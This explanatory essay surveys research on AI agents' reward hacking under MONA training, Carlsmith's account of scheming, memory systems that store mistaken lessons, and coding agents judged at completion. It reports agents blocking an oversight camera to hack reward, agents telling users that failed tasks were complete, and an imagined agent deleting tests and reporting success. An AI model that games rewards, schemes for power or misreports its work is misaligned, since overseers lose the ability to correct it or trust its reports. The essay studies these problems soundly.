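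With perfect estimates, the one-step agent learned the intended behaviour. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. The researchers then added random noise to the estimates to represent an overseer with poor foresight. The noise made the one-step agent less reliable, so the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent did the job without blocking the camera.

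Without any estimates from the overseer, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the job at all, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy estimates. Poor foresight can therefore be worse for safety than none, perhaps because random errors sometimes lead the overseer to approve a step towards the hack.

In a version where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. This suggests choosing a horizon long enough to do the work and shorter than the simplest way to cheat would take. But a designer who knew the simplest way to cheat could forbid it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that in practice designers would have to guess cautiously.

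A longer horizon can also produce a lower return, as in the left-or-right example in the first section. In one small case from the paper, a one-step agent earns 91, the best possible result, while a two-step agent takes a path that earns −91. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat the link between a longer horizon, more capability and more hacking as a rule of thumb.

Another experiment tested whether MONA agents avoided the hack only because they never came across it. The researchers started training with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behaviour.

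### When the overseer's judgement is learned

The overseer in the camera experiment had perfect knowledge, apart from the noise the researchers added. A real overseer would have to learn to recognise good actions. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) reported a first attempt at this in the same grid world.

Heath trained one simple model to predict how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict how likely it was to lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

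| | Ordinary training | MONA with perfect approval | MONA with learned approval, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the job as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about a million | about a million | 1,536 |

The figures for ordinary training and perfect approval come from data that Google DeepMind released. Heath confirmed the published contrast from these data but did not repeat the full training, so this checks the reported result but does not independently replicate it.

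The learned overseer never led to hacking, but that is weak evidence of safety. In about 88% of cases the agent neither did the job nor cheated, and blocking the camera takes some competence. The agent also had less than 1/600 of the original training, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. With more training, it might have learned either to do the job or to cheat. The result does show that the overseer is the hard part of MONA, because shortening the horizon takes one line in the training settings, but the overseer then has to supply the foresight that this removes.

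### Should the judge see the outcome?

Liang and colleagues improved their shopping chatbots by delaying the rating until the customer knew what had arrived. Farquhar and colleagues advise against relying on this method for future superhuman systems. They accept that hindsight addresses sycophancy, but argue that it encourages multi-step reward hacking, because an agent rewarded for outcomes can gain by manipulating the outcomes the judge sees. In a further experiment, reward hacking returned when the approval depended on outcomes, even though the agent still optimised only one step.

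They rank the ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task personally | Limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Rewards only actions whose use the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a successful hack and report only success |
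| Finishes the task personally in a simulator or in reality | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Waits for the real outcome | Becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

Liang's method belongs in the lower half of this list because the rating depends on a simulated outcome. The method still gives some protection, since a chatbot can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out.

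The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they worry about an agent corrupting different things. Liang and colleagues worry about the forecast, since the customer in their example judges poorly before delivery when most of what she knows about the television comes from the chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues worry about the outcome, since the agent in their example blocks the camera's view and makes it unreliable as evidence after the event.

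An independent overseer with the product specifications could solve the television problem without hindsight, by rejecting the false claim about 8K as soon as the chatbot made it. OpenAI did something similar when it trained GPT-5 on a score for sycophancy that required no knowledge of later events. Hindsight is also fairly safe in this case, because the chatbot can't change the television or the customer's need for 8K.

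People's judgement in hindsight becomes unreliable when the system can change the standard they judge it by. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob, once converted, approves of his conversion. If the recommender's reward depends on his final opinion, converting him is the best choice even with a horizon of one step. Likewise, a companion chatbot that people rate after a month has that month to make them dependent on it, and dependent users may rate it highly.

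If no overseer can predict an effect, MONA trains the agent as though that effect didn't exist. For example, nobody could predict from a single homework answer how a year of such answers would affect students' exam results. The only remedy is to observe outcomes, which developers can do without rewarding the agent for them. They could compare the overseer's past forecasts with what happened and correct the overseer's mistakes. If they did this often enough, however, the agent would again be learning from outcomes, including any it had distorted.

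### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy. Flattery takes only one step, so MONA would not have prevented the sycophancy in the April 2025 ChatGPT update, whose training horizon was already limited to a single response.

MONA also reduces performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. In a task with a flawed reward, a surprising strategy that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

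A company that trains with MONA sees the lower measured reward immediately, but it might never have noticed the hacks that MONA prevents, so it has little commercial reason to use the method. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against training current systems with MONA, except perhaps where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. They thought developers could still detect reward hacking and fix it before it did catastrophic harm, but they expected this to stop being true as systems became more capable. Their advice therefore depends on how well developers can monitor their models.

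The size of a step also matters. An overseer may be able to judge a single command, but if one step is an entire program, an agent can hide a complicated hack inside it even if it looks only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They concede that for a very capable system, the steps might have to be very small.

### Long episodes and long-term goals

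In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. He estimates a chance of about 25% that a model somewhat above human level would scheme if trained with standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks, and suggests that training on shorter tasks might reduce that chance.

Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training puts pressure on a model. If engineers reward a model for results a month after it acts, the episode lasts a month. A model that cares only about reward then has a reason to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process if that would increase its reward within the month. But training gives it no direct reason to care about the following year, and will penalise it for giving up reward this month to pursue a more distant goal. Carlsmith suspects that long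 episodes still make distant goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice in long-term planning, though he calls part of this suspicion hazy.

Long episodes are also impractical for some tasks. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year for each round of training. It can instead use short episodes and reward actions that seem likely to raise next year's profit. Carlsmith thinks the model may then learn to please the people who assess it, or it may come to care about the long-term result itself. In the second case, the model's goals could extend for years even if no training episode lasted more than a few minutes.

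MONA trains in much the same way, since its overseer rewards actions for how useful it expects them to be later. The theorem about control incentives shows that this training does not reward an agent for setting up later hacks, but it doesn't show what the agent will want. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue hacks that training never encouraged.

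Carlsmith adds that an assessor's forecast gives a less precise signal than the real outcome. A manager may be able to predict that a plan will make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also harm many people outside the company. Anyone who waited three years could see whether it did. Training on the forecast rewards the harmful and harmless versions of the plan equally, so it can't determine which of the two outcomes the model learns to pursue.

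## Agents that keep or lose the record of their failures

Developers stop adjusting a language model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, before they release it. After that, the model can adapt only through the text it is working with: its instructions, the conversation so far and any tool results. That text disappears when the session ends, and the next session starts from the same weights. An agent might spend an hour discovering that a booking system silently ignores dates in the American format, then use that format again the next morning.

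Developers can lengthen this memory span by saving text outside the model and inserting some of it into later sessions. Chang considers this essential. He writes that an agent without persistent memory "lives in an artificial present" and can't learn why its earlier reasoning failed.

### What learning from a failure takes

To learn from a failure, an agent has to notice it, record it, find its cause, retrieve the record when it next matters, and act differently. Text storage only lets the agent record the failure, and agents often fail at the other steps.

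Agents often don't notice that they have failed, so they have no failure to record. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tools, such as a calendar, that accept an outdated request without an error message. With complete documentation available, agents that relied on outdated experience failed in 348 runs, and in 347 of them they told the user that the task was done.

Even when a failure is visible, an agent may keep no usable record of it. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 failed attempts at simulated household tasks. In 31, the agent's main error was failing to retain what an earlier action had revealed, for example that a cabinet was locked.

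Finding the cause is harder, because an agent usually learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot that had to put a pen in a holder. In four of its seven training successes, the success signal arrived while the robot was making a late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be standing in the holder. The robot's memory contained a note that the cause was unclear, but also a recommendation to make late adjustments. With this memory, the robot succeeded in 5 of 20 tests.

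Retrieval usually depends on how similar the new task looks to an old one, so an agent can miss the lesson of a failure that had the same cause but happened on a different-looking task. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that even agents with the correct fact in their working text failed to act on it 45 to 53% of the time.

### Where Chang's claim holds

Between sessions, Chang's claim is true almost by definition. If the weights stay the same and no text carries over, nothing in the second session can depend on what went wrong in the first. But an agent can leave a record without a dedicated memory system. For example, a coding agent that adds a test for a bug it has just fixed leaves a record in the project, and the next session can run that test.

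The claim is false within a session. An agent that gets an error message can work out the cause and try something else, because the failed attempt is still in its context.

It is also false for the developer, who can collect records from many sessions and retrain the model on them, as Bansal and colleagues did with their simulated wholesaler. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) combines the two approaches: a model explores a problem with a memory of earlier attempts, and is then trained to do without that memory. Someone other than the agent can keep the record that these methods need.

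### Three kinds of regret

In *Trivium*, Chang (2026) tries to measure what an agent loses by failing to correct itself. He published the paper in June and substantially corrected it in August. It concerns agents that work through a long series of episodes using a causal model (a set of beliefs about what affects what). The paper defines three quantities.

*Outcome regret* is the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true causal model. *Epistemic regret* measures how little the agent believes in the true model. At each step it equals −log P, where P is the probability the agent gives to that model, so it is 0.01 when P is 99%, 0.69 when P is 50% and 4.6 when P is 1%. *Temporal regret* measures how long the agent goes on using a wrong model:

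temporal regret = sum over episodes e with a wrong model of Δₑ × E[min(τₑ, T)]

Here Δₑ is the loss per step in episode e, T is the number of steps in an episode, τₑ is the step at which the agent settles on the right model, and E is the expected value. If the agent doesn't settle on the right model before the episode ends, the whole episode counts.

Suppose an agent loses 0.2 per step while it uses a wrong model, or 10 per episode if it uses that model throughout a 50-step episode. An agent that corrects itself after 8 such episodes loses 80, while one that stays wrong for 500 loses 5,000. A short test would not distinguish them, because both lose the same amount per step while they are wrong.

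These quantities are hard to use outside a simulation because calculating them requires the true model. A deployed system has to use a substitute, such as its confidence in the model it has adopted. Chang warns that such a substitute can look reassuring when the adopted model is wrong. He also concedes that the word "regret" caused confusion because it has a different standard meaning in online learning theory, and he plans to use "liability" or "debt" in later work.

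### Why a record of outcomes is not enough

Suppose an agent that schedules deliveries finds that 30% of van deliveries arrive late but only 10% of bicycle deliveries do. Vans may be slower, or the company may use vans on busy days and bicycles on quiet ones, and busy days cause the delays. The records would be the same in either case.

The two explanations predict different results if the agent sends a bicycle on a busy day. The chance of a late delivery would fall to 10% if vans are the problem and stay at 30% if busy days are. An agent that never tries this can record a million more deliveries without learning which explanation is right.

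Chang proves a general version of this. When two causal models predict identical observations, an agent that only observes outcomes can remain wrong for a time proportional to the length of the run. An agent that can experiment needs a number of trials that grows only logarithmically with that length. Halving the size of the effect relative to the noise roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

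In a simulation with 20 runs, an agent that learned from outcomes alone ended up assigning a 98.9% probability to a causal link that didn't exist. An agent that could experiment assigned it 1.5%.

### What the corrected test shows

The main test lasted 500 episodes and was again run 20 times. One causal link appeared at episode 150 and disappeared at episode 300. Chang counted the episodes in which an agent had any link wrong.

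| Agent | Experiments? | Keeps a record between episodes? | Episodes with a wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivium | yes | yes | 7.8 |
| Trivium without lasting memory | yes | no | 2.5 |
| Outcomes only | no | no | 500 |
| Outcomes only, with memory | no | yes | 500 |

Trivium was wrong for about 2 episodes at the start and 5 or 6 around the two changes, with no errors in the other 350. The comparison is strong evidence that experiments help, but it gives no evidence that memory does. Memory didn't help the agent that learned only from outcomes, and the experimenting agent that discarded its memory was wrong less often than the one that kept it. The two experimenting agents ran different numbers of experiments per episode, so the test can't show that memory was useless either.

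Memory would matter more if a single episode were too short to answer the question. If an agent needs 100 trials to identify a cause and can run only 10 per episode, it can finish in ten episodes if it keeps the results. If it loses them after each episode, it may never finish. A fair test would give the same small number of trials to an agent that keeps its results and one that loses them.

The original version of the paper drew the opposite conclusion about memory because it used a different score, on which Trivium got 8.8 and the version without lasting memory got 67.0, where lower is better. But that score penalised agents for holding correct beliefs with too little confidence. An agent that gave a real link a probability of 80% incurred a penalty of 0.20 in every episode. The software also capped all probabilities at 99%, so even a perfect agent kept incurring a penalty of 0.01 per link.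 Chang has withdrawn his claim that the experiment showed errors growing logarithmically, and no longer treats the comparison as evidence for persistent memory.

Two of Trivium's components also did not work as designed. One was meant to detect changes in the environment and reopen the agent's conclusions, but it reacted to only 1 of 40 real changes. A more sensitive setting caught 8 but raised 46 false alarms. The agent still recovered within about five episodes because it never stopped updating its beliefs. The other was meant to repair the agent's beliefs after a change. Switching it off did not change how quickly those beliefs recovered, but the agent's planning model then lagged further behind them and was wrong for 10.1 episodes instead of 7.8.

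Chang also ran a test in which real language models solved school mathematics problems that came with misleading hints. In a full run of 500 episodes with Llama-3.3-70b, temporal regret fell from 248.8 to 2.4. It fell by factors of 9 to 19 for three other models, which had only 100 episodes and three runs each. Chang calls this evidence preliminary. None of the main experiments measured whether a better causal model led to better actions.

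### Agents that write lessons for themselves

Most memory systems for language models use written notes instead of an explicit causal model. An early example, Reflexion (2023), stores an agent's verbal reflections on its attempts. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) reran Reflexion with three open models on household, shopping and science tasks. Agents using Reflexion succeeded in 52.9% of tasks on average, compared with about 41% for a basic agent.

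*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to lessons that carry over to different tasks. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The system then writes a few lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and an explanation. Before a new task, it finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

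On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, this raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. Two other models gained 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points. Part of the gain came from failures. On the shopping tasks, the system succeeded 46.5% of the time when it learned only from successes and 49.7% when it also learned from failures. But an older method that stores workflows dropped from 44.4% to 42.2% when it was also given failures, so keeping failures helps only if the system can turn them into useful advice.

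Agents also seem to learn different things from successes and failures. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), agents that remembered only their failures were better at finding the right tools for a task, while agents that remembered only their successes made fewer unnecessary tool calls and finished in fewer turns.

Writing and reading lessons takes computation, however, and an agent could use that computation to keep working on the task. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, compared three memory methods with a plain agent that was allowed 15 steps per task instead of 10. With Gemini 3 Flash on WebArena, the plain agent succeeded in 44.8% of tasks, compared with 39.3% for ReasoningBank, and processed about 11% less text. It also had the best average with the two other models. On a set of office tasks,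 it tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6%.

The plain agent had a second advantage, because the researchers removed duplicate text from the web pages it read. When they did the same for the memory methods on the shopping tasks, the plain agent still did better. Newer models may have less to gain from written advice about websites. The comparison also provides little evidence about failures that an agent wouldn't discover by taking more steps, such as breaking a rule that a company has never written down.

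### Whether memory stops agents from repeating errors

Success rates don't show whether an agent repeats its mistakes. Liang, Zhong and colleagues measured this directly in 2,554 simulated household episodes. Each agent received a long record of earlier activity and then a task that depended on it. Their *error recurrence rate* counts actions that contradict the record, such as looking for a book where it used to be, trying a drawer that was locked, or ignoring a correction. For each episode they calculate

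min(1, repeated errors ÷ decisions that depend on memory)

and then average the results. The table shows GPT-5.4-mini with its full written history and with five memory systems. The last column covers only episodes in which an earlier action had failed.

| Memory | Error recurrence, all episodes | Error recurrence after a failed action |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| EMem | 24.3% | 17.1% |
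| TeleMem | 35.7% | 37.3% |
| MemVerse | 45.1% | 24.0% |
| MIRIX | 46.7% | 20.5% |
| MMA | 47.2% | 22.8% |

Three of the five memory systems made the agent repeat more errors than it did with its plain history. EMem, which the researchers built themselves, did best overall but hardly reduced repetition after a failed action. It reduced such repetition far more with two open models. With one of them, Mistral-Small-3.1, the rate fell from 30.8% to 3.8%. How much a memory system helps can therefore depend heavily on the model using it.

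Showing the agent more of the past didn't solve the problem. When Liang, Zhong and colleagues added as many old images as would fit in GPT-5.4-mini's context window, its success rate fell from 36.6% to 26.2%.

Any benefit of memory is hard to measure because an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) compared agents with and without memory over repeated runs. With memory, agents solved about 17 to 20 tasks that they had failed without it, and failed about 15 to 21 that they had solved. Two sets of runs without memory differed by a similar amount, about 18 tasks in each direction. Agents used their memories helpfully in 383 episodes, but in 68% of those, the agent without memory solved the task every time.

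### How stored memories preserve mistakes

A memory system can record a failure as a success. ReasoningBank relies on a model to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Hajimiri and colleagues checked its entries for the shopping tasks against the correct results and found that 52.9% of the "successes" with Gemini 3 Flash, and 59.5% with GPT-5.4-mini, came from failed attempts. The system presents these entries as advice that worked. With Gemini, agents referred to at least one stored memory in over 95% of tasks.

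Ouyang and colleagues had found ReasoningBank robust to this kind of error. Their judge was right 72.7% of the time, and when they simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate hardly changed. But the shares of wrong labels that Hajimiri and colleagues report for failures and successes imply that their judges were right only about 53% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 67% with GPT-5.4-mini, both below the simulated range. The simulation also flipped labels at random, while a real judge may repeat the same kind of mistake and fill the memory with similar bad advice.

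An agent can also store a wrong lesson from a run that was labelled correctly. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at 355 cases in which an agent using memory failed a task it had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared the failed and successful runs and traced 52% of the failures to a memory the agent had followed. In 70 cases the memory was wrong. In others, the agent applied a valid lesson to the wrong situation, misused it, or overlooked a better one. One agent failed a household task because it followed a stored rule that the task was over once an object was next to a lit lamp, although the run that the rule came from contradicted it.

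*Delivered, Not Used* found much less harm. Of 87 episodes that failed with memory but always succeeded without it, only one involved a harmful use of memory. The two papers tested different memory systems on different tasks, and both had to judge how a memory had affected a run. Lee and colleagues also found that an agent without memory failed 9.7% of the time when it repeated tasks it usually solved. Bad memories do cause failures, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often.

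Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its effects. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe a cycle they call *error reproduction*, in which an agent follows a mistaken lesson, the system records what the agent did, and the system later derives a new lesson with the same mistake from that record. In most of the settings they examined, lessons were more often associated with poor results if they came from runs in which the agent had seen a lesson that was itself associated with poor results. This is only a correlation, since hard tasks could produce poor results for both the earlier and later lessons.

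There is stronger evidence that stored lessons can make agents perform worse. In one comparison, agents used records of past attempts to write advice for each task, and the researchers varied whether the system kept the advice afterward or discarded it. Discarding it gave better results in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, the success rate was 54.7% when the system discarded the advice and 26.7% when it kept it.

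Lee and colleagues kept the lessons but linked each one to the full record of the attempt it came from, so that the agent could check the lesson against the record. Across eight sets of tasks, the agent scored 79.5 on average without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. With the links, it failed 4.5% of the tasks it normally solved, compared with 6.5% with the lessons alone. Both remedies preserve the original evidence, much as Chang proposes, so the first explanation of a failure can still be revised.

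Original evidence can still mislead an agent if the world has changed. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, agents completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then did a similar one after an unannounced change to the tool. In one case, the name of the calendar's field for participants had changed from "attendees" to "guests". The new name was in the tool's description, but an agent that remembered the old one used it anyway. The calendar accepted the request and created a meeting with nobody invited.

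In one set of tests, the documentation gave the allowed values but not what they meant. For example, it gave priority as 1 to 4 without specifying which end was urgent. Agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of these tasks, agents with current experience in all of them, and agents with outdated experience in 23%. The outdated experience was a correct record of a real success, yet it made agents do worse than those with no experience. Experienced agents looked at the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid, and the problem got worse the more earlier tasks they had completed.

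A longer memory span therefore helps only while the lesson remains true. Telling the agents that the tool had been updated made little difference. Having them check the result after each action did help, since the calendar would show that the meeting had no participants, but this more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

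## Coding agents judged at the moment they finish

In an old Chinese story, a farmer's horse runs away and the neighbours call it bad luck. The farmer says, "Maybe." When the horse returns with other horses, the neighbours call it good luck, and the farmer again says, "Maybe." His son then breaks a leg riding one of the horses. When soldiers come to conscript young men, they pass over the injured son.

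Chang uses the story to warn that a system learns the wrong lesson from labels given too early. Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software largely by themselves, get early labels very often, because the people who use or train them usually decide whether an agent succeeded as soon as it finishes.

Chang also describes an imaginary agent told to clean up a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history. It deletes tests, rewrites the documentation, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The repository may look tidier, but tests are small programs that check whether the code works, so the developers have lost their means of noticing the next mistake.

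### Two ways for a label to be wrong

The neighbours could not have done better by looking more closely, because whether the horse's escape was bad luck depended on events that had not happened yet. But the deleted tests were already missing when the agent finished, and anyone who compared the files before and after could have seen that. It was wrong to call the agent's work a success even then, because tidiness was a poor measure.

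A developer can tell these faults apart by asking whether the same measure, applied later, would have exposed the error. Whoever accepted the tidy repository made a measurement error, because it would score just as well for tidiness a month later. The neighbours made a horizon error, because they judged by whether the family was better off, and the answer changed after each event.

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a program and 90 of them pass their tests. The developers later undo 18 of the 90. Twelve had faults that a better test would have caught at once, such as a crash when a file is empty. The other six worked until software they relied on changed, and then the original tests began to fail.

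| How the developers check | Changes labelled a success | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests, on the day | 90 | 18 |
| Original tests, run again later | 84 | 12 |
| Better tests, on the day | 78 | 6 |
| Better tests, run again later | 72 | 0 |

Better tests on the day prevent 12 false successes, while waiting and running the old tests again catches only six.

Real records rarely show this split. If a user discovers the crash after three weeks, the developers undo the change late, and the problem looks like one that only time could have revealed. A count of undone changes therefore doesn't show how many of the problems came from judging too early.

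### What tests miss on the day

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent tries to fix each one, and an automatic grader runs tests on the result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes to find out whether changes that pass the tests are good enough to use.

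The reviewers didn't know who had written each change. They also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for noise in the reviewers' decisions. After this adjustment, the reviewers would still have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests. Some didn't fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and others were too poorly written.

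The reviewers judged the same code that the grader had approved, so no later events were involved. This is strong evidence of measurement error for the models tested, but the newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again.

The complaints about poorly written code are partly predictions. Maintainers dislike untidy code because they expect it to make the next change harder, and tests of the current change can't show whether it will.

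### When agents build on their own code

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the forecast in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents did the second and third tasks twice, starting once from the human developers' code and once from their own earlier work. The instructions and tests were the same both times, so apart from chance, any difference in results came from the starting code.

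The table covers five coding systems, each with two models. A task counts as solved only if the tests for that task and for all earlier ones pass.

| State of the agent's earlier work | Number of tasks | Solved from developers' code | Solved from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

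The agents never saw these tests, so they could leave a failure without knowing it, and they almost never repaired it afterwards. The gap in the first row is partly automatic, because an inherited failure also counts against the next task. But even when Pan and colleagues counted only the tests for the new task, the solve rate was 7.6 percentage points lower for agents starting from their own faulty code.

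Earlier work that had passed every test was as good a starting point as the developers' code. Most of the later problems therefore came from faults that a better test would have found when the work was finished. This result may not extend to large programs or long sequences of changes, because half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of code and each sequence had only three changes.

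Longer sequences leave more room for true horizon errors. In one *SlopCodeBench* problem (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then has to add JavaScript and C++, then new kinds of search, and finally Go, Rust and Java. A program that hard-codes Python's rules throughout can pass all the tests at the first stage and still need extensive rewriting at the second.

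The benchmark has 36 such problems with 196 stages in total, and none of the 15 models tested completed a whole problem without an error. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, or 28.1% excluding the tests carried over from earlier stages. In 77% of the runs, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated. Agents asked for cleaner code started with better code, but it deteriorated at the same rate.

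Orlanski and colleagues did not have agents attempt the later stages from well-designed code, so some of the decline may reflect harder tasks. Pan and colleagues' paired comparison is better evidence about causes, but it covers a shorter span. Poor design may do little harm over three small changes but a great deal over eight large ones.

Judging agents on a single task can also favour the wrong one. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on tasks of 5 to 15 rounds. The agent that scored highest on single rounds (78.9) came third (44.0) when agents had to continue from their own work. *SWE-CI* (2026) found that 20 models struggled to avoid breaking existing features as a program evolved.

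### What happens to accepted code

In real projects, a developer or agent proposes a change in a *pull request*, and the maintainers *merge* it if they accept it. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged pull requests from agents for 30 days each. They looked for later fixes to the same files, then used a language model, checked against human judgement, to decide whether each fix corrected the earlier change.

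By this measure, 4.5% of the agents' changes needed a fix within 30 days. In the same projects over the same period, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came within the first week.

Without the second check, the researchers would have counted 22.9% of the agents' changes as faulty, about five times the correct share. A label assigned later can also be based on a poor measure.

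*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects over 13 months. Developers and agents changed or removed lines written by agents about as often as lines written by humans, but more often to fix bugs. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Agents' code needed more upkeep relative to human code in projects that merged more changes without review.

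The results of these comparisons depend heavily on the method used. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports 88 analyses of the same 854,139 lines. Code from agents working under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code whichever method the researchers used. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that code from Devin, a more autonomous agent, was changed sooner than human code, but only three did once they allowed for lines in the same project being changed together.

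After Rahman and colleagues also corrected for mistakes in classifying why code was changed, about a quarter of the changes were bug fixes, for both agent and human code. This conflicts with Xia and Miller's result, so it's unclear whether agents' accepted code needs more repairs than human code.

### Counting finished work

Companies often judge coding agents by how much work gets finished. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers there, found that the company met the goal in the tenth month.

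The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features within 7 or 14 days. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues point out that such short-term measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain.

Human review also declined. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers can undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, so a steady rate of reversals is less reassuring when people review less.

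Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked work closer to the point where it reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

| Measure | Increase with all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (recorded sets of changes to the code) | 180% |
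| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 30% |

More new apps also appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute much of the shrinking effect to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases.

Concluding from commit counts that software production had nearly tripled would be a measurement error, since counting the same commits a year later would give the same total. The app figures are harder to interpret, because the extra apps may have little value, or people may need more than three months to find them. In the second case, three months was too soon to judge their usefulness.

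### When the agent reports its own success

Agents usually end a task with a summary of what they did, and a busy user may judge the work by that summary alone. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the agents that relied on outdated experience reported the task as complete in nearly every run they failed.

A pull request's description can also mislead reviewers. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research that found agents occasionally misdescribe their changes.

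Waiting would not have corrected either kind of report. One of Xu and colleagues' agents created a calendar meeting with no participants, and a description that doesn't match the code is wrong as soon as the agent writes it. A user needs a check that doesn't rely on the agent's account, such as opening the calendar or comparing the description with the changed files.

### How a false success spreads

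A false label does more damage when another system learns from it. Suppose an agent can work carefully or hastily. Careful changes pass their tests 85% of the time, and developers never have to undo the ones that pass. Hasty changes pass 95% of the time, but developers later have to undo a third of the ones that pass.

| Way of working | Passes tests | Passes and lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 85% | 85% |
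| Hasty | 95% | 63% |

Training that rewards an agent for passing tests favours haste, and the agent then works hastily on later tasks too. A reward that depended on whether the agent's changes lasted would favour care. When the agent writes the tests itself, as in the MONA experiment, it can exploit even more directly the fact that code can pass tests without working.

False successes can also become stored advice, as when the memory systems saved lessons from failed attempts as though those attempts had succeeded. Their errors can also spread through the code. In one of Pan and colleagues' cases, an agent's first change handled a file's lines incorrectly and failed the hidden tests. On the next task, the agent reused the faulty logic and failed again, although it solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

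A developer can repair faulty code or delete a bad lesson once someone finds it. A mistaken training reward is harder to undo, because training combines its effect with those of many other rewards in the model's weights. The developer may have to retrain from an earlier version of the model. Checking labels carefully is therefore most important when they will serve as training rewards.

### Labels that can change

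The easiest precaution is a provisional label. Instead of "success", the record might read "passed its tests on 5 March, check again on 4 April". Developers can use the change in the meantime, while a memory system marks the lesson as unconfirmed and the training process leaves the example out. Chang similarly says that a system should keep alternative interpretations open and delay irreversible conclusions while the evidence is incomplete. The label only helps if someone carries out the second check and has a measure that could change the verdict.

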